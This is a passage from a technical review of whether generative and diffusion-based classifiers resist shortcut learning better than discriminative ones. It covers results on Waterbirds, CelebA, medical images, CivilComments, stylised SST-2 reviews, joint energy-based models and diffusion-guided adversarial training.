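The figures for pretrained networks come from the experiments by Sagawa, Kirichenko, Izmailov and their colleagues described earlier. Pretraining alone cuts the diffusion classifier's lead from 47 points to between 6 and 19. Group DRO and last-layer retraining put the discriminative network 11 to 12 points ahead, but both need background labels for at least some images. The diffusion classifier needs none, so it remains attractive when nobody knows what the shortcut is.

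The pretrained networks also make effective robustness harder to judge. The diffusion classifier had nearly the same average accuracy as Sagawa and colleagues' network but did 19 points better in its worst group, so it seems to have an advantage over that network beyond general accuracy. But the two results come from different papers, and other pretrained networks did better in the worst group.

On CelebA, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining improved its performance but did not significantly close the gap with the diffusion classifier, which was trained from scratch. They call this comparison unfair because the ResNet had seen over a million extra labelled images. The comparison did not include group labels, so it does not show how a pretrained network with balanced last-layer retraining would perform against the diffusion classifier.

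A generator can also supply the balanced images that last-layer retraining needs. *SAGE* (2026) generates a validation set that better covers rare combinations of label and attribute, then uses it to retrain the last layer of a discriminative network. This improved worst-group accuracy on datasets including Waterbirds and CelebA without much loss of average accuracy. The final classifier needs one network run per image, whereas Li and colleagues' diffusion classifier needs 200 runs for an image with two possible labels and about 8,200 for an FMoW image with 62.

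### Medical images

Hospitals have good reason to want a classifier that resists shortcuts, but most medical tests of diffusion classifiers measure ordinary accuracy. In *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers That Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) compared diffusion classifiers with discriminative networks at distinguishing chest X-rays that show fluid around the lungs from those with no findings, and at recognising melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. They balanced the labels and split each dataset at random into training, validation and test images.

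| Classifier | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Best convolutional network | 91.6% | 94.4% |
| Best discriminative transformer | 86.9% | 95.9% |
| Best diffusion classifier trained from scratch | 86.1% | 91.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned | 85.0% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, not fine-tuned | 48.8% | 39.7% |

Favero and colleagues call the diffusion classifiers competitive. On skin lesions, the test set has only about 1,000 images, so chance could explain the difference between the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and the best transformer. On X-rays, the best diffusion classifier is 5.5 points behind the best convolutional network, a gap too large to be chance. The diffusion models had little tuning and no data augmentation, so they might improve.

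Favero and colleagues chose the label that had the lowest denoising error in the most noise draws. This majority vote worked better than averaging the errors, especially with many draws. A split vote also suggests that a classification is uncertain. When they set aside the 45% of Stable Diffusion's classifications that were least certain, its accuracy rose to 100% on skin lesions and 95% on X-rays. Classifying one image with 501 draws took 3.72 seconds on an A100 graphics processor.

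None of this tests for shortcuts, because the researchers split the images at random and any shortcut that worked in training would also work on the test images. Their diffusion models could still help to find one. The researchers add noise to an image, use the model to regenerate it under the other label, and compare the two versions. If changing the label from sick to healthy also removed medical equipment from the picture, that would suggest the model had associated the equipment with the disease.

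Chest tubes are a realistic example of a spurious correlation. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* notes that X-ray collections for pneumothorax, or air around the lung, often include many patients who already have a chest tube. A classifier may learn to detect the tube and miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. The paper uses diffusion pretraining to reveal such confounders.

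A generative classifier could make the same mistake. As an invented example, suppose a tube appears in 60% of the training images with pneumothorax and 3% of those without. Seeing a tube multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by 20, and seeing none multiplies them by 0.40/0.97, or about 0.41. A classifier with an exact model of p(x|y) would therefore treat a missing tube as evidence against pneumothorax. It would diagnose an untreated patient correctly only if the signs in the lung outweighed that evidence.

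Researchers have begun to test diffusion classifiers for shortcuts on synthetic brain scans, which allow more control than real ones. A program can deform an average brain in separate ways to represent a disease, a spurious attribute and an individual's anatomy. Researchers can then train the same classifier on scans with and without the spurious attribute, and any consistent difference in its errors must come from that attribute.

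## Do generative text classifiers avoid shortcuts?

Generative and discriminative classifiers are simpler to compare on text than on images. An autoregressive model computes p(x|y) directly, without using a denoising score as a proxy, and the same architecture can predict a text from its label or a label from its text. Researchers were also classifying text by likelihood, using the noisy channel approach, long before diffusion classifiers appeared.

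### The noisy channel

In Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, a sender transmits a message, noise distorts it, and the receiver tries to recover the original. Speech recognition fits this picture, with the speaker's words as the message and the sound as the distorted version. Machine translation fits it less obviously. To translate a French sentence f, one assumes that the writer had an English sentence e in mind and that the channel turned it into French, then picks the e with the largest p(f|e) p(e). Because p(e) measures only how natural the English is, it can be estimated from English text alone, which is far more plentiful than translated pairs.

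A channel model is a generative classifier that treats the label as the message sent and the text as the message received. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, contrast it with what they call a direct model, using a film review that reads "A three-hour cinema master class". The direct model reads the review and compares the probabilities that "It was great" or "It was terrible" comes next. The channel model puts each of those sentences first and compares how probable the review is after it, so it has to account for every word of the review.

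An early neural generative text classifier appeared in *Generative Concatenative Nets Jointly Learn to Write and Classify Reviews* (2015), which trained a recurrent network to write reviews one character at a time and used the network's likelihoods to infer labels.

### Recurrent networks and new labels

*Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues, 2017) compares the two approaches using LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word and update an internal memory as they go. The discriminative network averages its internal states over the document and predicts the label from that average. The generative network predicts each word from the earlier words and a vector representing the label. To score a label, it multiplies the likelihood of the text given that label by the label's frequency in the training data.

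With full training sets of 115,000 to 1,395,000 documents, the discriminative network was 1.5 to 6.9 points more accurate on all six datasets than a generative network that shared most of its weights across labels. With 5 to 1,000 examples per label, the generative network did better in almost all cases on five of the six. Ng and Jordan had derived this crossover for linear classifiers.

Yogatama and colleagues also trained the networks on one label at a time, without letting them go back to earlier labels.

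| Dataset | Discriminative, all labels together | Generative, all labels together | Discriminative, one label at a time | Generative, one label at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 topics) | 92.1% | 90.6% | 40.5% | 90.2% |
| Yelp reviews (2 ratings) | 92.6% | 88.2% | 57.2% | 86.4% |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 98.7% | 95.4% | 8.3% | 95.7% |
| Yahoo (10 topics) | 73.7% | 69.3% | 10.0% | 68.5% |

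The discriminative network learned to give every document the newest label, so its accuracy on Yahoo and DBPedia was at or near chance. The generative network had an advantage because it was first trained on the unlabeled text of the whole training set, including documents from the later classes. But a generative version with a separate network for each label did about as well without this pretraining, since adding a label does not change the networks for the other labels.

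In another test, one label had no training examples, only a word vector for its name, such as "sports". The discriminative network never predicted the missing label. The generative network at first predicted it for only about 1% of the documents that had that label. After training on its own predictions for the label, it correctly labeled 54% to 83% of them on AG News, depending on the topic. On Yahoo, it correctly labeled less than 20% for every topic except sports.

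Yogatama and colleagues present these results as evidence of robustness to shifts in the data distribution, but the shifts change the set of labels, and the documents still come from the same source. No spurious attribute stops predicting the label, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the classifiers rely on shortcuts.

Generative training was also slower, taking about two hours rather than 20 minutes on the smallest dataset and two days rather than six hours on the largest. It also carries a privacy risk. Makroo, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)* that fully generative text classifiers leak the most about whether a given text was in their training data.

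### Sixteen examples and a frozen language model

Min and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, and left its weights unchanged or nearly so. They gave it 16 labelled examples from each of 11 datasets. Some methods put the examples in the prompt. Others used them for prompt tuning, which learns a few vectors to place before the text, or for head tuning, which changes only the model's output layer. Because results with so few examples vary a lot, they tried four wordings of the labels and five random sets of examples, and reported the worst result as well as the average.

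| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, best direct model | 55.8% | 43.6% |
| Examples in the prompt, best channel model | 58.9% | 50.8% |
| Prompt tuning, direct | 48.4% | 29.5% |
| Prompt tuning, channel | 61.7% | 53.0% |
| Head tuning, direct | 57.7% | 47.1% |

The channel models' main advantage is stability. With examples in the prompt, a direct model had the highest best-case accuracy on most datasets, but its results varied more.

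Part of this stability probably comes from the prior. If we draw 16 examples at random from two equally common labels, the split is 11 to 5 or more uneven about one time in five. A direct model can learn from such a sample that one label is more common. Min and colleagues' channel model assumes all labels are equally common, whatever the sample. When they reduced the share of negative reviews among the 16 examples, the prompt-tuned channel model's accuracy barely changed, while the direct models' accuracy fell. Repeating the rarer examples helped the direct models, but not enough to close the gap when the imbalance was severe.

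When the training examples included only one of the two labels, the tuned direct models scored about 50% on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and the prompt-tuned channel model scored 85.5%. The test reviews were about evenly split between positive and negative, so the channel model's assumption of equal priors was correct. The same assumption would have reduced accuracy on test data as uneven as the training sample.

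Head tuning, a direct method, overtook the channel model at 64 examples, and direct prompt tuning did so with full training sets. Even with 16 examples, head tuning was far ahead on two tasks where the label is a weak predictor of the text's wording. It scored 54.1% against the channel model's 37.1% at identifying the type of answer a question calls for, and 86.3% against 75.5% at telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

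Later comparisons used small transformers. In 2025, Kasa and colleagues trained models of up to 12 layers from scratch, and Li and colleagues trained generative classifiers with up to 42 million parameters. The 2026 study of shortcuts by Kasa and colleagues used the 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Li and colleagues note that people use language models for sentiment analysis, code completion and reasoning by predicting the output from the input, and they propose the reverse as future work. These results may therefore not carry over to the much larger models now in use.

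A chatbot asked whether a comment is toxic works much like a pseudo-generative classifier. It learned to predict text, but to answer, it reads the comment and then produces a label, without having to compare the comment's likelihood under "toxic" and "non-toxic".

### Opposite results on CivilComments

CivilComments contains about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic, and the majority vote set its label. Crowdworkers also marked which identities a comment mentions, such as Muslim or female. A classifier's likely shortcut is to treat the mention of certain identities as a sign of toxicity. Koh and colleagues score a classifier on 16 overlapping groups, one for toxic and one for non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, and report the lowest accuracy among the groups.

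Li and colleagues' generative classifier was 61.4% accurate on its worst group, compared with 53.3% for a discriminative encoder, but its overall accuracy was much lower, at 79.8% against 90.6%. Rebalancing the labels in training raised the encoder's worst-group accuracy to 58.1%, which narrowed the generative classifier's lead to 3.3 points. The rebalanced encoder's overall accuracy was still 90.1%.

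Kasa and colleagues' 2026 results support the opposite conclusion. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with overall accuracy in brackets. Models of the first three sizes started from random weights.

| Classifier | Small | Medium | Large | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (discriminative) | 38.1% (91.6%) | 43.3% (91.7%) | 42.2% (91.9%) | 44.8% (93.0%) |
| GPT-2, label first (generative) | 0.0% (88.6%) | 27.1% (89.7%) | 36.7% (90.0%) | 32.8% (88.3%) |
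| GPT-2, label last (pseudo-generative) | 3.8% (89.3%) | 52.9% (91.6%) | 54.0% (92.1%) | 40.6% (92.5%) |
| Masked model (pseudo-generative) | 0.0% (88.6%) | 48.3% (92.3%) | 44.2% (92.1%) | 50.0% (92.5%) |

The generative classifier performs worse than BERT at every size. The pseudo-generative classifiers beat BERT at medium and large sizes, but after pretraining only the masked model beats it.

The smallest generative model's worst-group accuracy of zero is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it appears. The dataset table in *Fairness Reprogramming* (2022) lists about 11% of the comments as toxic. A program that labeled every comment non-toxic would therefore be right nearly 89% of the time, with a weighted F1 of about 0.83 and an accuracy of zero on every toxic group. The smallest generative model and the small masked model both have an accuracy of 88.6%, a weighted F1 of 0.833 and a worst-group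 accuracy of zero. Both apparently learned to label every comment non-toxic, which doesn't require any information about identities.

### The decision threshold

This problem also affects larger models. When one label is eight times as common as the other, worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the classifier's threshold for labeling a comment toxic.

Suppose a comment's words are three times as likely under "toxic" as under "non-toxic". With equal priors, the probability of "toxic" is 75%. With the true prior of about 11%, it is 28%, so the predicted label changes to "non-toxic". As with blond hair in CelebA, assuming equal priors favours the rarer label. This can lower overall accuracy but raise the worst-group score if the worst group consists of toxic comments.

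Koh and colleagues' experiments show how large this effect can be. Their standard classifier, a pretrained DistilBERT encoder, did worse on toxic comments than on non-toxic ones. Balancing the two labels in training raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2% and lowered average accuracy from 92.2% to 89.8%. This 13-point gain required no generative objective and no information about identities, and it is larger than the 8-point lead of Li and colleagues' generative classifier over their encoder. In a similar label-balanced model, accuracy was still lowest on toxic comments that mention Christians (69.2%), but it was only slightly higher on non-toxic comments that mention Black people (72.2%).

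Li and colleagues' text classifier seems to have a low threshold for "toxic", judging by its scores. Its overall accuracy of 79.8% is lower than if it had always answered "non-toxic". Even if it had missed every toxic comment, it would still have had to flag about one in ten harmless ones to make that many errors. Li and colleagues write that the classifier picks the label with the lowest loss on the text, which leaves out the prior, p(y). But the pseudocode in their appendix multiplies by p(y), so it is unclear from the paper which rule produced the scores.

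The papers don't show that Kasa and colleagues used the true prior while Li and colleagues did not. Kasa and colleagues also state that they assume equal priors, but their printed formula starts its sum at the label token. If their program scored that token, it would have included the learned prior, which would favour "non-toxic" by about 8 to 1. Whatever the reason, their generative models' overall accuracy of 88% to 90% suggests a stricter threshold for "toxic" than in Li and colleagues' model.

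Publishing each group's accuracy over a range of thresholds would let readers compare the classifiers at the same overall accuracy and see whether the generative one still treats comments about some identities differently.

### Checkpoints, groups, pretraining and architecture

The two studies also chose their models differently. Li and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best class-balanced accuracy, which gives toxic comments half the weight. Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which gives toxic comments about 11%. A classifier that always answers "non-toxic" scores 0.50 on the first measure but 0.83 on the second, so selecting by weighted F1 is more likely to keep a model that misses toxic comments. However, each study applied its rule to both kinds of classifier, so the difference in rules would explain the reversal only if it affected generative models more.

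The papers use slightly different groups. Koh and colleagues merged several small identities into "LGBTQ" and "other religions" so that every group would have at least 500 test comments. Kasa and colleagues instead list "homosexual gay or lesbian" and "Jewish". Each is only part of a merged group, so it contains fewer comments, which makes the lowest score noisier and probably lower. Li and colleagues used Koh and colleagues' benchmark and presumably its groups. The different groups make it unsafe to compare scores across the papers, but they do not explain why the generative classifier leads in one and trails in the other.

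Chance may account for some of the smaller gaps. Koh and colleagues averaged five runs because the results vary, and the worst-group accuracy of their standard classifier had a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Kasa and colleagues used one random seed for their text models. If their runs vary as much, the 5.5-point gap between the large BERT and the large generative GPT-2 could easily be noise. The gaps of 12 points for the pretrained models and 16 for the medium ones are less likely to be noise.

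Pretraining does not explain the conflict well. Li and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, but Kasa and colleagues did the same in three of their four settings, and the generative classifier trailed in all three. The gap was more than twice as wide for the pretrained models as for the large models trained from scratch, though these models also differ slightly in size.

Architecture strongly affects worst-group accuracy. In the comparison of training objectives described earlier, Li and colleagues' discriminative model with the same architecture as their generative one scored 35.7% in its worst group, while their discriminative encoder scored 53.3%. These two discriminative models had nearly the same overall accuracy. The gap of almost 18 points between their worst-group scores is more than twice the generative classifier's lead over the encoder.

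But architecture cannot explain the sharpest disagreement, which is over whether putting the label first helps. Both studies trained an autoregressive model with the label first and a matching one with the label last. In Li and colleagues' results, putting the label first raised worst-group accuracy from 35.4% to 61.4%. In Kasa and colleagues' large models, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 54.0% to 36.7%. The label-last models had almost the same overall accuracy in the two studies, at 91.7% and 92.1%, but the label-first models had 79.8% and 90.0%. This again suggests that the threshold explains much of the disagreement, though only the groups' scores at other thresholds could confirm it.

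### Slang and Shakespeare

Kasa and colleagues' other text experiment largely avoids the problem of a rare label. They took film reviews from SST-2, where positive and negative reviews are about equally common, and had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite them in Gen Z slang ("Ngl this movie's lowkey intense") or Shakespearean English without changing the sentiment. In training, most positive reviews were in slang and most negative ones were Shakespearean. At test time the style was random, so a classifier that relied on style would misclassify positive Shakespearean reviews and negative slang ones.

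When 90% of the training reviews followed the pattern, GPT-2, used as a generative classifier, scored close to zero in its worst group, while BERT scored about 27%. The gap grew steadily as the correlation rose from 50% to 90%. Kasa and colleagues found the same ranking at every model size and with different amounts of training data.

Both models relied heavily on style, since even 27% is well below chance. Kasa and colleagues report that overall accuracy was similar, at about 90%. That figure presumably comes from reviews with the training correlation, where a classifier that looked only at style would score 90%. It cannot come from the random-style test, because each of the four groups makes up about a quarter of those reviews, so a model that fails completely on one group can score at most about 75% overall.

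An exact generative classifier should have done better than zero. When style and label have a 90/10 correlation, a review's style favours one label by 9 to 1 however many stylised words the review contains, so clear sentiment could still outweigh the style. An inexact model may count the same evidence repeatedly, as naive Bayes did with the two records of sand. If each of 20 words in a slang review favours "positive" by 1.2 to 1, a model that multiplies these ratios will find that style alone favours "positive" by 38 to 1. This would explain why a shortcut spread over the whole text hurts a generative classifier so much, although Kasa and colleagues did not measure the evidence word by word.

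They also consider whether GPT-2 might just be bad at reading Shakespearean English. They argue that it would then do equally badly on positive and negative Shakespearean reviews. That does not quite follow, because a model that cannot read the sentiment of such a review still recognises the style, and after 90/10 training its best guess is "negative". It would then get nearly all the negative reviews right and nearly all the positive ones wrong, the same pattern a shortcut produces.

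At a 50/50 correlation, where style carries no information about sentiment, GPT-2's worst-group accuracy was already substantially below BERT's. Some of the gap therefore reflects a weaker classifier, and only its growth at higher correlations suggests reliance on the shortcut. Even that growth may not come from the training objective alone, because BERT and GPT-2 also differ in how they attend to the text and in their pretraining.

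## What happens when generative and discriminative training are combined?

The pseudo-generative text classifiers already combine the two kinds of training, because they learn to predict both the text and the label. Their objective is one way of splitting the joint probability, with a weight λ on the second term:

log p(y|x) + λ log p(x)

When the weight λ on log p(x) is 0, training is purely discriminative, and when it is 1, the objective is the full joint likelihood. The weight matters when no setting of the parameters is best for both log p(x) and log p(y|x). Suppose one setting gives an average log p(x) of −100 and an average log p(y|x) of −0.6, while a second gives −101 and −0.1. The second predicts labels much better, but at λ = 1 its total is −101.1, compared with −100.6 for the first, so training selects the worse classifier. The better classifier has the higher total only when λ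 is below 0.5.

In 2006, Lasserre, Bishop and Minka proposed another way to move between the two approaches. They use one copy of the parameters to model the labels given the inputs and another to model the inputs, and add a prior that pulls the copies together. Training is generative if the prior forces the copies to be identical, and discriminative if it lets them vary independently.

### Logits as energies

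Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, put both terms into an ordinary image classifier. Such a network computes a number f(x)[y], called a logit, for each label, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. They treat each logit as a negative energy, so that a low energy means that the image and label go well together:

p(x,y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

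log p(x) = log Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]) − log Z

The constant Z is the sum of exp(f(x)[y]) over every label and every possible image. Dividing p(x,y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the usual softmax.

The joint energy-based model (JEM) uses the overall level of a classifier's logits, which standard training ignores, to describe how plausible an image is. With two labels, for example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 7 and 5. But the log of the summed exponentials is 2.13 for the first pair and 7.13 for the second, so JEM gives the image a density about 150 times as high with the second pair.

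Nobody can compute Z for images, so JEM compares real images with samples from the model:

1. Train on labelled images with cross-entropy, as usual.
2. Take an image from a store of earlier samples or, 5% of the time, start from random noise.
3. Change it in 20 small steps, each of which moves towards a higher log p(x) and adds a little noise.
4. Adjust the weights to raise log p(x) on real images and lower it on the samples.

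Once the samples resemble real images, the two adjustments in step 4 roughly cancel.

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, standard training | 95.8% |
| JEM, trained on p(y\|x) and p(x) | 92.9% |
| JEM, trained on p(x\|y) and p(y) | 30.1% |

JEM scores 2.9 points below the standard network, mostly because Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values. This change alone raised the standard network's error from 4.2% to 6.4%, so less than one point of the gap is attributable to the generative term.

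The two versions of JEM have the same objective, since p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y), but the version trained on p(y|x) and p(x) is 63 points more accurate. Cross-entropy gives an exact gradient for p(y|x), whereas the gradient for p(x|y) is estimated from short sampling runs that only approximate the model's distribution. JEM's accuracy therefore depends on its discriminative term. JEM also classifies with a softmax, which makes it closer to a pseudo-generative classifier than to one that compares p(x|y) across labels.

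The generative term improved calibration. On CIFAR-100, JEM was almost perfectly calibrated, while a standard network with the same architecture was badly overconfident. JEM was two points less accurate, at 72.2%.

It also helped with the house-number problem. Glow's likelihood ranked a random CIFAR-10 image above a random house number only 5% of the time, while JEM's did so 67% of the time. But the standard network's confidence in its top label separated them even better, at 93%. With celebrity faces instead of house numbers, JEM's likelihood did better, at 75% against 62% for the standard network's confidence.

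Training runs regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart them with lower learning rates or more regularisation. Each sampling step also takes about as much computation as a normal training step. Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, report that these models still classify less accurately than a standard classifier and generate worse images than the best generators. Yang and colleagues reduced both gaps by smoothing the energy function and by leaving artificially altered training images out of the p(x) term.

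### Changing the weight in one architecture

JEMs make it possible to change the objective while keeping the network the same. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 versions on each dataset, with a weight α that rises from 0 to 1:

(1 − α) log p(y|x) + α c log p(x)

The factor c rescales the generative term so that both terms change the network's weights by similar amounts. Without it, the gradients could differ by orders of magnitude, and changing α would have little effect on the balance between the terms.

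A mixture did best on four other comparisons with people, as it did on agreement with their errors. The best α was 0.3 for relying on the parts of an object that people find informative and 0.8 for matching how people's answers vary on ambiguous pictures.

A previous study had found that a generative model predicted people's judgements of gloss (how shiny a surface looks) better than a discriminative one, but the two models had different architectures. In the controlled comparison, where the models shared an architecture, the purely discriminative model did better than the purely generative one, and a model trained with an equal mixture of the two objectives did best.

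At α = 1, the generative end of this scale, the network learns p(x) without labels, so it is not a generative classifier and is not taught which images show cats. Chang Ortega and colleagues leave it out of one shape-bias comparison for this reason. Their results support adding some p(x) training to discriminative training, but they do not show that a mixture beats a model trained on p(x|y).

### A joint model on ImageNet

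A newer joint energy-based model, DAT (short for dual adversarial training), works at ImageNet scale. Sudakov and colleagues tested it under the same shifts as their other classifiers. These are the results for DAT and three models with similar ImageNet accuracy:

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Gaussian noise | JPEG compression | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
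| DAT (joint) | 76.4% | 37.9% | 36.4% | 56.9% | 70.9% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-101 (discriminative) | 77.7% | 39.3% | 27.8% | 39.1% | 61.8% | 4.7% |
| DiT, smaller (diffusion) | 77.1% | 39.3% | 36.1% | 46.7% | 64.2% | 13.3% |
| RandAR, smaller (random orders) | 78.0% | 46.3% | 40.6% | 58.9% | 68.7% | 14.5% |

DAT is well ahead of the ResNet on sketches, noise and compression, but slightly behind on renditions and ImageNet-A. It has no effective robustness on ImageNet-A, where diffusion classifiers had shown it most clearly.

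DAT's gains may come from its architecture or its adversarial training rather than from modelling p(x). It uses ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional design than the ResNet. Training on adversarial images tends to make networks less sensitive to fine detail, which could help with noise, compression and sketches even without a generative term.

Resistance to attacks is separate from accuracy under natural shift. JEM withstood adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 images much better than a standard network, though at many attack strengths it did worse than networks trained specifically to resist them. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) explains that an energy model might help because adversarial images usually lie near or beyond the edge of the data distribution, where density is low and energy is high. Its method trains on clean, generated and adversarial images together to bring their energies closer.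 The photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered, so there may be no such energy gap for training to close, which is consistent with DAT's 3.4%.

### Flow classifiers

Fetaya and colleagues found that adding a classification term to Glow greatly improved its accuracy but made it a worse model of images. Ardizzone and colleagues (2020) developed IB-INN, a flow classifier in which a weight β controls this trade-off. A larger β puts more emphasis on predicting the label. IB-INN uses the information bottleneck, the idea that a good representation keeps what predicts the label and discards the rest. Mackowiak and colleagues (2021) used the same design to explain classifications and detect unfamiliar images.

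Chen and colleagues tested IB-INN with β = 1 on their 100-class subset of ImageNet. IB-INN represents each label as a Gaussian cluster, so it can classify an image by its distance from each cluster instead of running the network once per label. It therefore needed about as much compute as a ResNet-101, but its accuracy was only 51.1%, compared with 92.1% for the ResNet. On ImageNet-A, IB-INN scored 3.2% and the ResNet scored 6.8%.

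With β = 1, the image and label terms have equal weight, so the objective is close to the ordinary joint likelihood. The test therefore does not show how a flow classifier with a stronger label term would perform under shift.

### Fine-tuning against wrong labels

Chen and colleagues' own classifier, based on VAR, starts with purely generative training and then learns to separate the labels. For each image x with true label y, the fine-tuning also picks a wrong label y′ and minimises:

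−log σ(a · r(x,y)) − b · log σ(−a · r(x,y′))

Here r(x,y) is the log-likelihood of the image under label y minus its log-likelihood in the original, frozen model. The function σ is the S-shaped curve from logistic regression, and a and b are constants. The loss falls when the image becomes more likely under its true label and less likely under the wrong one.

They compared this with averaging the likelihoods of ten slightly noisy copies, which needs no further training.

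| VAR classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 71.9% | 30.6% | 19.5% | 36.0% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 88.7% | 80.3% | 34.5% | 25.8% | 34.8% | 9.9% |
| Ten noisy copies | 88.3% | 77.1% | 33.6% | 24.8% | 40.4% | 11.0% |
| Both | 89.7% | 81.2% | 33.9% | 26.7% | 36.0% | 10.9% |

Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on sketches by 1.2 points, or about 12 of 1,000 images, which could easily be chance. The comparison with noisy copies is stronger evidence of a trade-off. Fine-tuning and noisy copies each raised ImageNet accuracy by about five points, but the fine-tuned model scored 5.6 points lower on sketches than the model that used noisy copies. Adding fine-tuning to the noisy copies also lowered sketch accuracy, from 40.4% to 36.0%.

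The trade-off does not extend to every shift. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on ImageNetV2, renditions and ObjectNet, and the differences on ImageNet-A are too small to interpret. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the model focus on class-specific information. If some of that information is colour or surface detail, focusing on it would help with photographs but not with sketches.

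One advantage of generative classifiers, their resistance to forgetting old classes when learning new ones, survived the fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on five ImageNet classes and then on five others. A ResNet-50 forgot the original five completely and averaged 41.2% over both sets. The fine-tuned VAR classifier averaged 77.4%, and a diffusion classifier without fine-tuning averaged 76.0%. Separate networks kept the new classes from overwriting the old ones, as in Yogatama and colleagues' experiments with text, and the networks' likelihoods remained comparable after the fine-tuning.

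### Adapting at test time

A generative model can also help a discriminative classifier after training. Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) use a diffusion model to adapt the classifier to each test image:

1. The classifier assigns a probability to each label.
2. The diffusion model receives an average of the labels' representations, weighted by these probabilities.
3. It removes noise from the test image, and the method measures the error.
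4. Gradient descent changes the classifier's weights to reduce that error, and the classifier tries again.

If the classifier gives similar probabilities to "Samoyed" and "Great Pyrenees", the update favours whichever label reduces the diffusion model's error more. The diffusion model runs on one blended label at a time instead of on every label separately. It can also pass its own shortcuts on to the classifier. For a cow on a beach, the label "camel" may reduce the error on the sand by more than "cow" reduces the error on the animal, and the update would then make the classifier worse.

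A JEM can be used to adjust an image before classifying it, without changing the model's weights. Grathwohl and colleagues applied up to ten sampling steps to each test image, which moved it towards a higher density under the model. This made the classifier more resistant to adversarial changes.

Chang Ortega and colleagues did the same with cue-conflict images. The sampling steps raised shape bias when α was at least 0.3 and had almost no effect on the purely discriminative network. The steps also weakened fine texture in the images, so part of their effect may be similar to that of blurring, which raised OpenCLIP's shape bias without a generative model.

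### Diffusion features and adversarial attacks

Another way to combine the approaches is to train a generative model first and then put a discriminative classifier, or head, on its internal features. This classifier needs only one run per image and never compares likelihoods.

*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) combines the two kinds of training by building classifiers on diffusion models that had learned from images without labels. Each image was given added noise and passed through the frozen diffusion network, and a small classification head was trained on the resulting features. On CIFAR-10, one of these classifiers was 81% accurate on clean images and 46% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard collection of adversarial attacks. A discriminative transformer was 97.9% accurate on clean images but 0% accurate under the same attacks.

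Much of that resistance came from the fresh noise the classifier adds each time it runs, which makes it hard for an attacker to find a change that works reliably. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with an attack that averages over many noise draws, the 46% fell to 17.3%.

The amount of noise also had a large effect in Yagoda and colleagues' own results. With the same diffusion network and type of head, extracting features at timestep 90 instead of 10 lowered one classifier's clean accuracy from 88% to 73% and raised its accuracy under a 20-step attack from 2% to 39%.

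Huang and colleagues removed the randomness by fixing the noise, and trained a linear head on diffusion features. The classifier still withstood small adversarial changes better than a standard network did, but it needed adversarial training to compete with the best methods.

Diffusion features were more useful for guiding the training of another classifier. Huang and colleagues pushed a classifier's features towards those of a frozen diffusion model, and this also worked on ImageNet. They tried the method on two networks pretrained without labels, and they added it to adversarial training with generated images.

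| Network on ImageNet | Clean images, without and with diffusion guidance | Attacked images, without and with diffusion guidance |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 74.4%, 76.3% | 54.3%, 56.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7%, 76.9% | 54.9%, 55.5% |

The diffusion model is no longer needed once training ends, so a purely discriminative classifier keeps this benefit. On CIFAR-10, guidance worked better than turning the diffusion encoder into a classifier. With adversarial training on real images only, the guided network scored 57.7% under attack and the fine-tuned encoder scored 55.8%.

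Other pretrained features could not replace those of the diffusion model. Huang and colleagues tried DINOv3 (a successor to DINOv2), CLIP and a masked autoencoder, but training collapsed within a few epochs each time, even with much weaker guidance. Like the diffusion model, the masked autoencoder learns by reconstructing images, in its case by filling in hidden patches, so reconstruction alone does not seem to be enough. Huang and colleagues think the features also have to come from training on noisy images.

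Diffusion guidance also made the classifier spread its information across more directions in its internal features. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary adversarial training needed 14 directions to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, while one trained with guidance needed 42. When training also included generated images, guidance raised the number only from 11 to 15. This fits the idea that generative training preserves features that label prediction would discard, but the extra directions could encode backgrounds as well as objects.

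### Does the benefit survive under natural shift?

A discriminative head can reintroduce a shortcut even if the features it uses are complete. If a generative model's features record both the cow-like shape and the sand, a head trained on unlimited photos with the usual correlation still assigns "cow" the same 36% probability as before.

In the VAE experiment with blue patches on blond faces, a classifier trained on the VAE's latent vector did as badly as an ordinary discriminative network when the patch moved. Chroma-VAE avoided this failure only by separating out the shortcut before training its classification head.

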